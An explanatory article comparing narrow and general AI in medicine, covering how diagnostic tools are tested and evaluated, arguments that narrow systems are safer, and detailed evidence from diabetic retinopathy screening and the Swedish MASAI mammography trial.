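# Narrow and General AI in Medical Diagnosis, Education and Scientific Research

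## What narrow and general AI are, and how a tool for one task is tested

Narrow artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data to do one task, with a fixed kind of input and output. Examples include programs that check a photograph of the retina for diabetic eye disease, estimate which sums a pupil can do, or predict a protein's shape from its sequence. A general-purpose model can take on many tasks that its developers never individually specified. The most familiar examples are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from enormous quantities of text and images.

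Narrow and general AI are both now used in medicine, teaching and research. Harvard Medical School's *Researchers chart course for the design, testing, and implementation of next-gen AI* described most medical models then in use as "narrow specialists", good for one or two jobs such as scanning mammograms. Pranav Rajpurkar, a researcher there, regards this as a limitation because everyday medicine involves an endless variety of symptoms and choices. Other writers think this limitation makes narrow systems safe. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which systems count as narrow and how those systems were tested.

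### Three kinds of system

People debating narrow and general AI tend to conflate a model trained for a single task, a specialised product built on a general-purpose model, and a general-purpose model used directly.

The retinal program is a single-task model. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, José Daniel Sánchez (2026), a medical researcher in Quito, reports a trial in which the program screened 900 people with diabetes and no specialist re-read the images. Med-PaLM is a specialised product. *Position*, a paper arguing for specialised medical AI, describes it as a version of a general language model adapted to medical questions (Wasi, 2026). GPT-4 is a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. Sánchez also reports a trial in which physicians could consult it directly while they worked through written diagnostic cases.

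Med-PaLM, which answers medical questions, and a retinal classifier could both be called narrow because they stay within medicine, but they are restricted in different ways. The classifier can only return a grade, whatever image it receives. A product like Med-PaLM can accept and produce any sentence. It is built on a model with much wider abilities, and further training, instructions and filters restrict it to medicine.

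People also make the opposite mistake and call language models narrow because their basic training consists of predicting the next word. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, points out that predicting text well requires so many different capabilities that the training produces a general system anyway.

Every narrow tool should have a stated intended use. This specifies the task, users, patients or pupils, and setting for which the makers tested the tool and, where the law requires, a regulator authorised it. An intended use is fairly easy to state for a retinal classifier but very hard for a chatbot.

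### Measuring how often a tool is right

Researchers test a tool by comparing its outputs with a reference standard, meaning the best available answer, such as a biopsy result, an expert panel's verdict or the result of a laboratory experiment. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

A doctor looking at an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this alarm is real. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition. With prevalence $p$:

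$$\text{predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Take a tool whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, and run it on 1,000 people.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Correctly left unflagged | 810 | 891 |
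| Positive predictive value | 50% | about 8% |

The tool is the same in both columns, but half its alarms are false when one person in ten has the condition, and eleven in twelve are false when one in a hundred has it. The same arithmetic applies outside medicine. If an equally accurate tool checks a thousand pupils' essays for copying, and ten of the pupils copied, it flags nine of those ten and 99 honest pupils.

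Most tools produce a score, and someone then chooses the cut-off above which a score counts as an alarm. A lower cut-off catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case. *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide for cancer clinicians, explains that an AUROC of 0.5 means the model cannot distinguish cases from non-cases, and 1.0 means it distinguishes them perfectly.

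The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and what actually happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will turn out to have the condition. Halving every risk that a model reports changes its calibration but not its AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* (2026), on appendicitis in children, warns that a badly calibrated model can do harm even when its discrimination looks excellent. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* (2026) describes a quick check, which is to divide the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted. A result of 2 means that the model predicted half as many events as occurred.

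None of this shows whether acting on the alarms does more good than harm. The appendicitis review points to decision curve analysis, which weighs true alarms against false ones across the cut-offs a clinician might reasonably use. Suppose a clinician using the tool in the table above would accept nine false alarms to find one real case. At 10% prevalence, the tool finds 90 cases, and its 90 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding ten of them. At 1%, it finds nine cases, but its 99 false alarms cancel out the benefit of finding eleven, so this clinician would do better without it.

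### From stored data to daily use

A good score means little unless we know whose data produced it. Validation usually starts with old records and moves towards testing with live patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review on choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages in nearly the order below.

Developers first test a model retrospectively, by holding back part of the data they have collected and scoring the model on it. This is cheap and can show that the task is feasible, but it cannot reveal a flaw that the held-back data share with the training data. Wasi mentions vision models that learn scanner artefacts instead of disease. If one machine scanned most of the sick patients, a model can score well by recognising the machine. Matching clinicians on old cases also does not show that patients would do better. *Evolution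 of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* (2026) makes this point about a dementia study, and adds that a computing time of under a minute excludes the time taken by data transfer, unusable scans and the clinician's review.

External validation tests the finished model on people, places or data not used to build it. Such tests often expose a model's reliance on one scanner or one hospital's habits. The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. An external test samples only some of the possible shifts. It also uses records assembled after the event, so it cannot show whether the right inputs will arrive in time on a working ward.

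A hospital can test a tool on current patients in a silent trial, in which the model processes their data but clinicians do not see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports such a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. Researchers predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions over the first six months of 2024, stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, and later compared them with the actual stays. A silent trial also measures practical problems that can make a tool fail. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* (2026) lists missing data, delays and how often the alarm would go off, and the heart-rhythm review adds how often the model encounters patients it does not support.

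Nobody acts on the predictions made in a silent trial, so wrong ones don't affect patient care. However, this raises difficult questions about consent when a correct prediction might have helped a patient. Practice also varies, and there is still no formal guidance on how to run such a trial, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of deployed systems. A silent trial also cannot show what clinicians would do with the output.

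In a prospective trial, clinicians see the tool's output. Researchers record changes in decisions, extra investigations, time spent and occasions when staff overrode the tool. A model that does well on its own may help clinicians little at this stage. In the GPT-4 trial, the model alone scored 92%, while physicians with access to it scored 76% and physicians without it scored 74%. The difference between the two physician groups could easily be chance. The trial used written cases, so it is only indirect evidence about a clinic, but it is still a good reason not to infer how a doctor will perform with a tool from how the tool performs alone.

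An outcome trial measures whether people end up better off. Ideally, researchers randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool. They may instead assign whole wards, because staff who use the tool for one patient may treat the next one differently. Finding more disease is not in itself a better outcome. Sánchez notes that two randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy found more precancerous growths but measured neither bowel cancer nor deaths. MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, counted the cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, but it did not measure deaths either. Outcome trials are expensive, as *AI as an intervention* (2025) acknowledges, and each tests a particular version of a tool in a particular setting.

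The next step is to monitor the tool in use. Scanners, patients and software versions all change, and monitoring can catch a decline in performance that earlier tests could not have predicted. The data are hard to interpret because when staff act on a warning and prevent the event, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. There is also little evidence that hospitals monitor these tools well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found few direct studies of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

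In education, an examination result or a later measure of learning takes the place of the patient's outcome; in research, an experiment does.

A narrow task makes thorough testing possible, but few products go through the whole sequence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) looked at eye-imaging products in Europe, Australia and America. Among these narrow tools, LumineticsCore had been tested in a randomised trial, SELENA+ had reached a silent trial, and OphtAI had only retrospective evidence. The reviewers found no peer-reviewed clinical evidence for DeepDee. More broadly, *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) cites evaluations in which prospective trials supported fewer than 10% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved.

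### Who can overrule the tool

Testing never removes every error, so professional oversight matters: a qualified person can check, correct or refuse an output before it takes effect. This oversight has roughly three degrees.

Some tools only advise the doctor. During a colonoscopy, for example, detection software marks a possible growth on the screen, and the doctor looks and decides. Doctors may accept a tool's output even when their own judgement would have been better. This tendency is called automation bias, and experiments have found it in people who read mammograms. Doctors who work with automated help may also become less skilled at working without it over time. There is some early evidence of this deskilling from colonoscopy.

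The tool may instead sort cases so that people can focus where their attention seems most useful. In MASAI, AI-supported reading replaced the standard two readings per scan and cut the radiologists' workload. Radiologists still made the decisions, but their workload fell because they looked less at some scans. A cancer that the software ranks as low risk therefore gets less scrutiny than it would have before.

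The tool may also decide alone, as the retinal program does when it issues a result without a specialist checking the image. People still exercise control by validating the tool beforehand, setting rules about whom to screen, and following up afterward, but none of these steps will catch an individual error before the patient receives the result.

Breadth and autonomy vary separately. The retinal program is extremely narrow and acts alone, while GPT-4 in the physicians' trial was general and only advised. Aguirre treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as distinct properties and proposes the heaviest legal liability for systems that are high on all three. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would stay under existing regulation.

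### The case that narrow systems are safer

The most detailed argument is in the engineer Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler was replying to the fear that very capable AI must take the form of a single agent pursuing its own goals. He proposed that people could get the same benefits from many AI services, each performing a bounded task.

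Drexler's main example is translation. The system takes in text, produces a translation, and the task is over. It might draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry to translate well, but it would apply that knowledge only to the translation. Drexler wants to bound the task and doesn't mind how much the system knows.

A stable product is developed before it is used and does not change itself during use, so its makers can test it at length before release and expect it to behave the same way afterwards.

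Drexler argues that optimising a system harder for a bounded task can make it less dangerous, contrary to what people often assume. Abilities that the task does not need use computing power, so pressure for efficiency will remove them. He compares this with a racing car and a bus, neither of which can do the other's job. Such a system has limited reach, because it cannot pass on information that it never received, and skills far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent".

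Aguirre's version rests on predictability. A chess program may play moves that no human could foresee, but it will only play chess. A general-purpose model can surprise its developers in the subjects it covers, the kinds of things it does and the answers it gives. He therefore wants governments to block the most powerful autonomous general systems and encourage "Tool AI", which includes narrow models and general ones under firm human control. He thinks society would give up surprisingly little. AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4.

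Part of Aguirre's case is true by definition, as he more or less admits when he writes that predictable scope and behaviour is just another way to define narrow AI. That leaves open whether a given product is narrow in his sense. Drexler's argument has more content, but it depends on developers optimising for one task and counting the cost of everything else. His own example, translation, now supports it less well, because general language models translate and do much else. Their makers found one broad model worth the expense. A model bought for one task can still do others. So Drexler's argument seems to fit a retinal classifier well and a specialised product like Med-PaLM much less well.

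Wasi offers a medical version as a proof. Let $T$ be the number of tasks, $P$ the share that a model gets right and $C$ the cost of an error. The general model's risk is $T(1-P_{\text{general}})C$ and the specialised model's is $(1-P_{\text{special}})C$. $C$ appears in both expressions and cancels, so Wasi is wrong to conclude that the ratio between them grows without bound as $C$ increases. $T$ also cancels in a fair comparison, since a hospital with $T$ tasks would need $T$ specialised tools, each making its own errors. The comparison then depends on whether the specialised model makes fewer mistakes on the task, which Wasi assumes but which has to be settled by head-to-head tests.

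### Objections

Aguirre concedes that narrow models may be brittle in unusual cases, and that an adversary may be able to exploit this. He gives driving as an example of a task that seems narrow but takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably. Drexler notes that a model that learns only from roads may not anticipate a child running after a ball, which is rare on roads and common in playgrounds. He would fix this by combining several focused components. Aguirre suggests spending part of the training on general ability and the rest on a narrower range of skills, as a backstop. Both remedies give up some of the simplicity that made the single-task model attractive.

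People also use tools outside their intended use. Fixed behaviour makes a model easier to test, but the model will perform the same calculation on a patient unlike any in its training data unless its developers have taught it to abstain. Alarms can also become less reliable when the patients are not unusual. Moving the tool in the table from a specialist clinic, where one person in ten has the condition, to general screening, where one in a hundred does, reduces the share of alarms that are correct from 50% to about 8%, with no fault in the software. General-purpose models do little to solve this problem, since nobody can list their uses in advance, let alone test them all.

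A narrow system can work exactly as its makers intended and still do harm within its own field. Testing does less to answer this objection than any other. Drexler himself cites AI that makes games more addictive or tunes messages for appeal with no regard for truth, and he accepts that bad actors could use bounded services for bad ends. Aguirre says much the same about tools in general, noting that a chainsaw isn't safe just because it lacks the inherent danger of a pet tiger. He would put an expert virology system in a stricter licensing tier even if it were narrow and only answered questions.

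## Diabetic eye screening without a clinician reading the image

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults. Treatment works best early, often before the patient notices anything wrong, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule.

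IDx-DR, the retinal program mentioned above, is now called LumineticsCore and can be used to screen patients in the family doctor's office. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image.

### From photograph to referral

An operator on the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. One centres on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, the part of the retina that provides sharp central vision. An image-quality algorithm checks the focus, exposure and colour, and whether the photographs show the right area. If they fail, the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient drops to widen the pupils and can then try three more times.

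Once the photographs pass, a diagnostic algorithm uses separate detectors, most of them neural networks, to find typical signs of disease such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another trained model combines their outputs into a single result, which is either to refer the patient to an eye care professional because of "more than mild" retinopathy or to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

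If the photographs never pass the quality check, the patient gets no result. The clinic should then retest the patient immediately or refer them, because the photographs may have been spoiled by a condition that needs treatment, such as a cataract, or retinopathy that already threatens their sight.

### The trial behind the authorisation

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites in 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training.

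IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial. To guard against bias, the researchers fixed the endpoints and the analysis in advance, and an outside company locked the software and kept IDx away from it and from the results until the data were final. Expert photographers took a second set of pictures of each patient's eyes, with the pupils dilated. These covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first set and came with a scan that measures retinal thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's results, and their majority verdict was the main reference standard.

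The software flagged 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The trial's reported sensitivity was 87.2% and its reported specificity was 90.7%. These differ slightly from the rates in the raw counts, mainly because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases, and the specificity figure corrects for this.

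Both figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5%, but the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be somewhat below its 85% target. The trial did rule out a sensitivity of 75%, which was the formal test.

An almost identical version had reached 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference standard, photographs taken by novices and a less selected group of patients. The lower figure still compares well with earlier studies, in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye found between 33% and 73% of cases when judged against the same grading scale. The software also flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of retinopathy, so the people it missed mostly had less severe disease. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, and a repeat test a year later offers another chance to catch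 it.

About a quarter of the positive results in the trial were false, and the share would be higher where retinopathy is rarer. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* puts the positive predictive value at 73% when 24% of patients have the condition, as they did in the trial. False positives are easier to accept here than in most of medicine, because they lead to an eye examination that the patient should probably have had anyway.

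The sensitivity calculation left out 33 people for whom the software produced no result. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy. If we count those ten as missed cases, sensitivity falls from 87% to 83%. If the clinic refers everyone without a result, as it should, 183 of the 208 people with the disease (88%) are referred to an eye doctor. This 88% measures how well the screening service works when staff follow the instructions, not how well the software detects disease. Another 40 people had no usable reference grade. If the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

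The trial also shows a drawback of narrow AI. Eleven people had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration. The software worked as designed, but a clinician looking at the same photographs might have noticed these signs.

### Ordinary clinics

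Google tried a different retinal program in Thai clinics, where nurses took the photographs. Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) described the results in *A human-centered evaluation of a deep learning system deployed in clinics*. Some rooms were too bright for good photographs, and the program rejected many images. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing photographs that looked good enough to them.

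Better routines seem to help. Khan and Malik (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* that immediate feedback reduced the number of unreadable images in a later national programme in Thailand. That programme covered 7,651 examinations, with a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%, according to Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*.

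Unreadable images were a much larger problem at a German diabetes centre. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared IDx-DR with RetCAD, a program that gives each eye a severity score from 0 to 5. Staff could not take any photograph of 98 of the 1,716 patients (5.7%), so neither program could assess them. IDx-DR needs four photographs, and another 35 patients had an incomplete set, so 7.8% of patients lacked enough photographs for it. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of a further 25.5% as too poor, which left a third of all patients without a result from it.

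IDx-DR probably failed to give a result for some of the German patients mainly because staff never used drops to widen their pupils. In the American trial, almost a quarter of patients needed the drops. An ophthalmologist who read the German photographs could assess only 1,217 patients, not many more than the 1,145 for whom IDx-DR gave a result. Better photographs would therefore have helped more than a program that accepted poorer ones.

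The table shows how much the treatment of these patients affects the results. It covers people with more than mild retinopathy. Some rows are calculated from the published counts. The two studies used different reference standards, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| | American trial | German centre |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 208 | 313 |
| Flagged by IDx-DR | 173 | 165 |
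| Wrongly cleared | 25 | 18 |
| No result | 10 | 130 |
| Sensitivity among people with a result | 87% | 90% |
| Sensitivity if no result counts as a miss | 83% | 53% |
| Share referred if everyone without a result is referred | 88% | 94% |

Going by the last row, the German service looks safe, but it would have to send 900 of its 1,716 patients to an ophthalmologist. That is still 48% fewer examinations than if every patient went.

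RetCAD scored everyone who had a photograph but, at the manufacturer's settings, found only 70% of the cases among them. Poschkamp and colleagues lowered the cut-off for referral, which raised sensitivity from 70% to 94% but reduced specificity from 94% to 69%. They chose and tested the new cut-off on the same patients, so it may perform less well in other patients.

A program can also accept photographs that it should reject. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) first compared several commercial programs on 250 people in northern India. They dropped one that had FDA authorisation because it gave too many false positives. Another flagged 446 of 500 eyes, although only 133 had retinopathy. They chose the best of the remaining programs, had its developer improve it, and installed it at a community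 health centre in Punjab, where it screened 343 people.

The reported sensitivity for retinopathy was 99.6%, with a specificity of 64.7%. These figures can't be right, because the software flagged 124 eyes and human graders found retinopathy in 189. Even if all 124 flags were correct, sensitivity could be no higher than 66%. The two figures were almost certainly swapped, since a sensitivity of 64.7% would mean about 122 of the 124 flags were correct, which fits the counts. The positive and negative predictive values seem to have been swapped too.

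On the corrected reading, sensitivity did not rise after the company retrained its software, since it was 68% in the first comparison and about 65% in use. This matters because Duggal and colleagues go on to give reasons for a large rise. The reported sensitivity of 79% for retinopathy serious enough to refer does agree with the counts.

The software did worst on macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can threaten sight. It found about nine of 34 affected eyes, a sensitivity of 26.5%. Human graders judged the photographs of 50 eyes unreadable, but the software accepted most of them, including those of all 21 eyes with cataracts. Its very low rejection rate therefore looks like a weakness, because accepting a bad photograph may send a patient home with false reassurance, when rejecting it would have alerted the clinic to a problem.

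Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based system at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. The system, which works without an internet connection, found 10 of the 11 people with referable retinopathy and wrongly flagged four of the 1,187 people without it. With so few cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 58.7% to 100%.

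The specificity is less impressive than it looks, since most of the participants were general outpatients with no known diabetes. The results also exclude 391 adults, about a quarter of those enrolled, who had no usable photographs. The problem was worse among those who most needed the test, as 28 of the 80 participants with known diabetes in the final group had no readable eye. The human graders used the same photographs as the software, so disease not visible in the photographs did not count as a miss. A later examination with dilated pupils found one such case. Sam and colleagues also cite a study of the same system in Dominica, where sensitivity was only about 80%.

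### Whether patients reach an eye doctor

Screening can save someone's sight only if they then get treatment. In the Indian study, the health centre referred 64 people. The researchers reached 28 of them and found that only nine had sought care, five of them at places with no eye service. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. In Liberia, 218 of the 739 people referred to the eye clinic went.

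The evidence from richer settings is more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies, five from the United States and one from Rwanda. In an American randomised trial of IDx-DR with young people, all 81 in the AI group completed screening, compared with 18 of 82 in the control group. Of the 25 in the AI group who needed follow-up, 16 attended. In the Rwandan trial, 51% of patients with an AI assessment attended follow-up within a month, compared with 40% of those without one.

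Rahmati and colleagues think the immediate result explains the better attendance. This is plausible, since a patient who hears the result during the visit does not have to be traced later. Their overall odds ratio of 1.89 is hard to interpret because it is lower than their separate figures for both adults (2.75) and young people (11.06). These studies measured attendance, not eyesight. Better attendance should prevent some blindness, but researchers have mostly not measured whether it does.

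### What the FDA authorises

Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page that reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision, shows that the agency set narrow limits on the program's use. The software is for adults with diabetes not previously diagnosed with retinopathy, and it must use photographs from one model of camera. Clinics must not use it to look for glaucoma or any other disease. Some of the German patients would not have met these limits, since the youngest was six and a few of the photographs came from another camera.

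IDx-DR came to market through the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on sale. The FDA created a new class of device for it. Makers of devices in this class must test accuracy under the expected conditions of use, supply a training programme for operators and check that the training works. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that later products of the same type can use the 510(k) route, where their makers have to show that they are substantially equivalent to IDx-DR. The riskiest devices need full premarket approval, which is more demanding.

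Devices that take the 510(k) route can still undergo new trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reported three prospective studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Several of its authors work for the manufacturer.

The version of IDx-DR in the pivotal trial was locked, so it did not learn from the patients it screened. In a small repeat study, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, and 23 of them got the same result from every readable set of images. A locked program can improve only when the manufacturer releases a new version, which raises the question of how much the program can change before the earlier evidence no longer applies.

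IDx agreed a protocol with the FDA that specifies which changes are large enough to require a new 510(k) application. One update went through this process in 2022, which took 269 days according to the 510k Database. For a version with a cheaper handheld camera, the company ran a new prospective study at eight clinics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one photograph per eye instead of two, with less contrast and less coverage of the retina.

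Manufacturers can now also ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what might go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device stays within its intended use. The 2022 update of IDx-DR had no such plan. These plans suit a single-task device well because its makers can list the likely changes and retest the same few measures of accuracy each time.

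The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025. Most of these devices assist a clinician, who still makes the decision. The agency has a separate policy for some software that only gives clinicians recommendations.

Manufacturers' duties after a device goes on sale also include reporting adverse events and maintaining a quality system, according to an FDA (2023) clearance letter for another device. But reporting depends on someone noticing the harm. When IDx-DR gives a patient a false negative result, no clinician has read the photograph, so the error may go unnoticed until the next examination.

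### Who is liable for a missed case

Family doctors often can't judge a retinal photograph, and eye specialists never see the patients whom the software clears. If one of these patients loses their sight, it is hard to say which clinician made the mistake.

In its contracts, the maker of IDx-DR accepts liability for diagnostic errors. Hanhart and colleagues call this exceptional. Most AI companies disclaim liability, which leaves doctors liable for a tool they had little control over. A company can probably accept this risk more easily when its product does one task with a known error rate, because it can estimate how many mistakes it will have to pay for.

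A contract between a company and a clinic does not necessarily stop a patient from suing the clinic, and Hanhart and colleagues regard the wider question of who is responsible as unresolved. The answer presumably depends on what went wrong. If the software clears a good photograph that shows advanced disease, the case against the manufacturer looks fairly strong. It looks weaker if the clinic uses the wrong camera or screens someone outside the intended use. If the software gives no result and nobody arranges an appointment, the failure seems to be the clinic's.

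## Breast screening: AI sorts the scans and radiologists decide

Mammograms are X-rays of the breast. Screening programmes offer them regularly to women without symptoms, in the hope of finding cancers early. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists look at every scan. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 women. Double reading is a lot of work for this small gain, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

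Unlike the retinal program, breast-screening software usually leaves a radiologist to read every scan, but it affects how much attention each scan gets.

### How the Swedish trial worked

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. 172 women opted out. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, and the second could see the first one's assessment. They could refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

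In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker, the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, had trained and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the 0.7% of cases where the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

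For scans scoring 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. They reasoned that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on scans they knew were low risk and look harder at those they knew were high risk. This seems sensible, but it means the radiologist's opinion is not independent of the software's score.

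### What the trial found

The researchers first checked safety after about 80,000 women had enrolled. They feared that single reading might miss cancers, and could have stopped the trial if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000 women. The detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group.

The software ranked the scans well. Of the 244 cancers that radiologists had found in the AI group at that point, 208 were among the 2,875 scans that scored 10, about one cancer per 14 scans. Only six were among the 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7, about one per 5,000. These figures may slightly overstate the software's performance, since radiologists who knew a scan had a low score may have been less likely to spot a cancer in it.

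*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added results from two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled round.

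| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

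Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group, because more than nine in ten scans had one reader instead of two. They still found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives.

### Why interval cancers are a better measure than detection

Higher detection can include overdiagnosis, in which a woman gets treatment for a cancer that grows so slowly it would never have caused trouble.

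Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues point out that none of the extra ductal in situ cancers, the main type, were of the lowest grade, which is reassuring. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. However, the AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, which have a poor prognosis, compared with six in the control group. We can't determine from detection figures how many of the extra cancers were worth finding.

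Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. If AI-supported reading catches dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers, whereas finding harmless cancers would not change the number. Older detection software shows why the type of cancer found matters. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which it increased the detection of in situ cancers by 34%, a rise that could have been due to chance, with no matching increase in invasive ones. The software also raised more false alarms, and its use in screening proved hard to justify.

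Better reading of mammograms can prevent only some interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women who later had an interval cancer. Radiologists could see signs of cancer in only 37 of the women (31%). The others may have had a tumour that grew after the scan or did not show up on it.

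### What the interval-cancer result establishes

The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* therefore reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", and the headline of ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) claimed a 12% reduction. A breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement.

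The 12% reduction in interval cancers comes from a difference of 11 cancers among nearly 106,000 women. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the software made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant.

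The trial established non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Given the work that AI-supported reading saved, Lång and colleagues had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval therefore had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. The researchers had also planned to test for superiority, but the result does not support it, because showing a reduction would have required an upper end below 1.00.

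If the true rates were the ones observed, a trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12% reduction.

Lund University also reported 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers (43 cases compared with 59). A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from those counts runs from 51% fewer to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

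The absolute numbers are more useful to people who run screening programmes. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women, with a 95% interval from 70 fewer to 28 more. A programme that can't find enough radiologists could reasonably accept that risk in return for 44% fewer readings.

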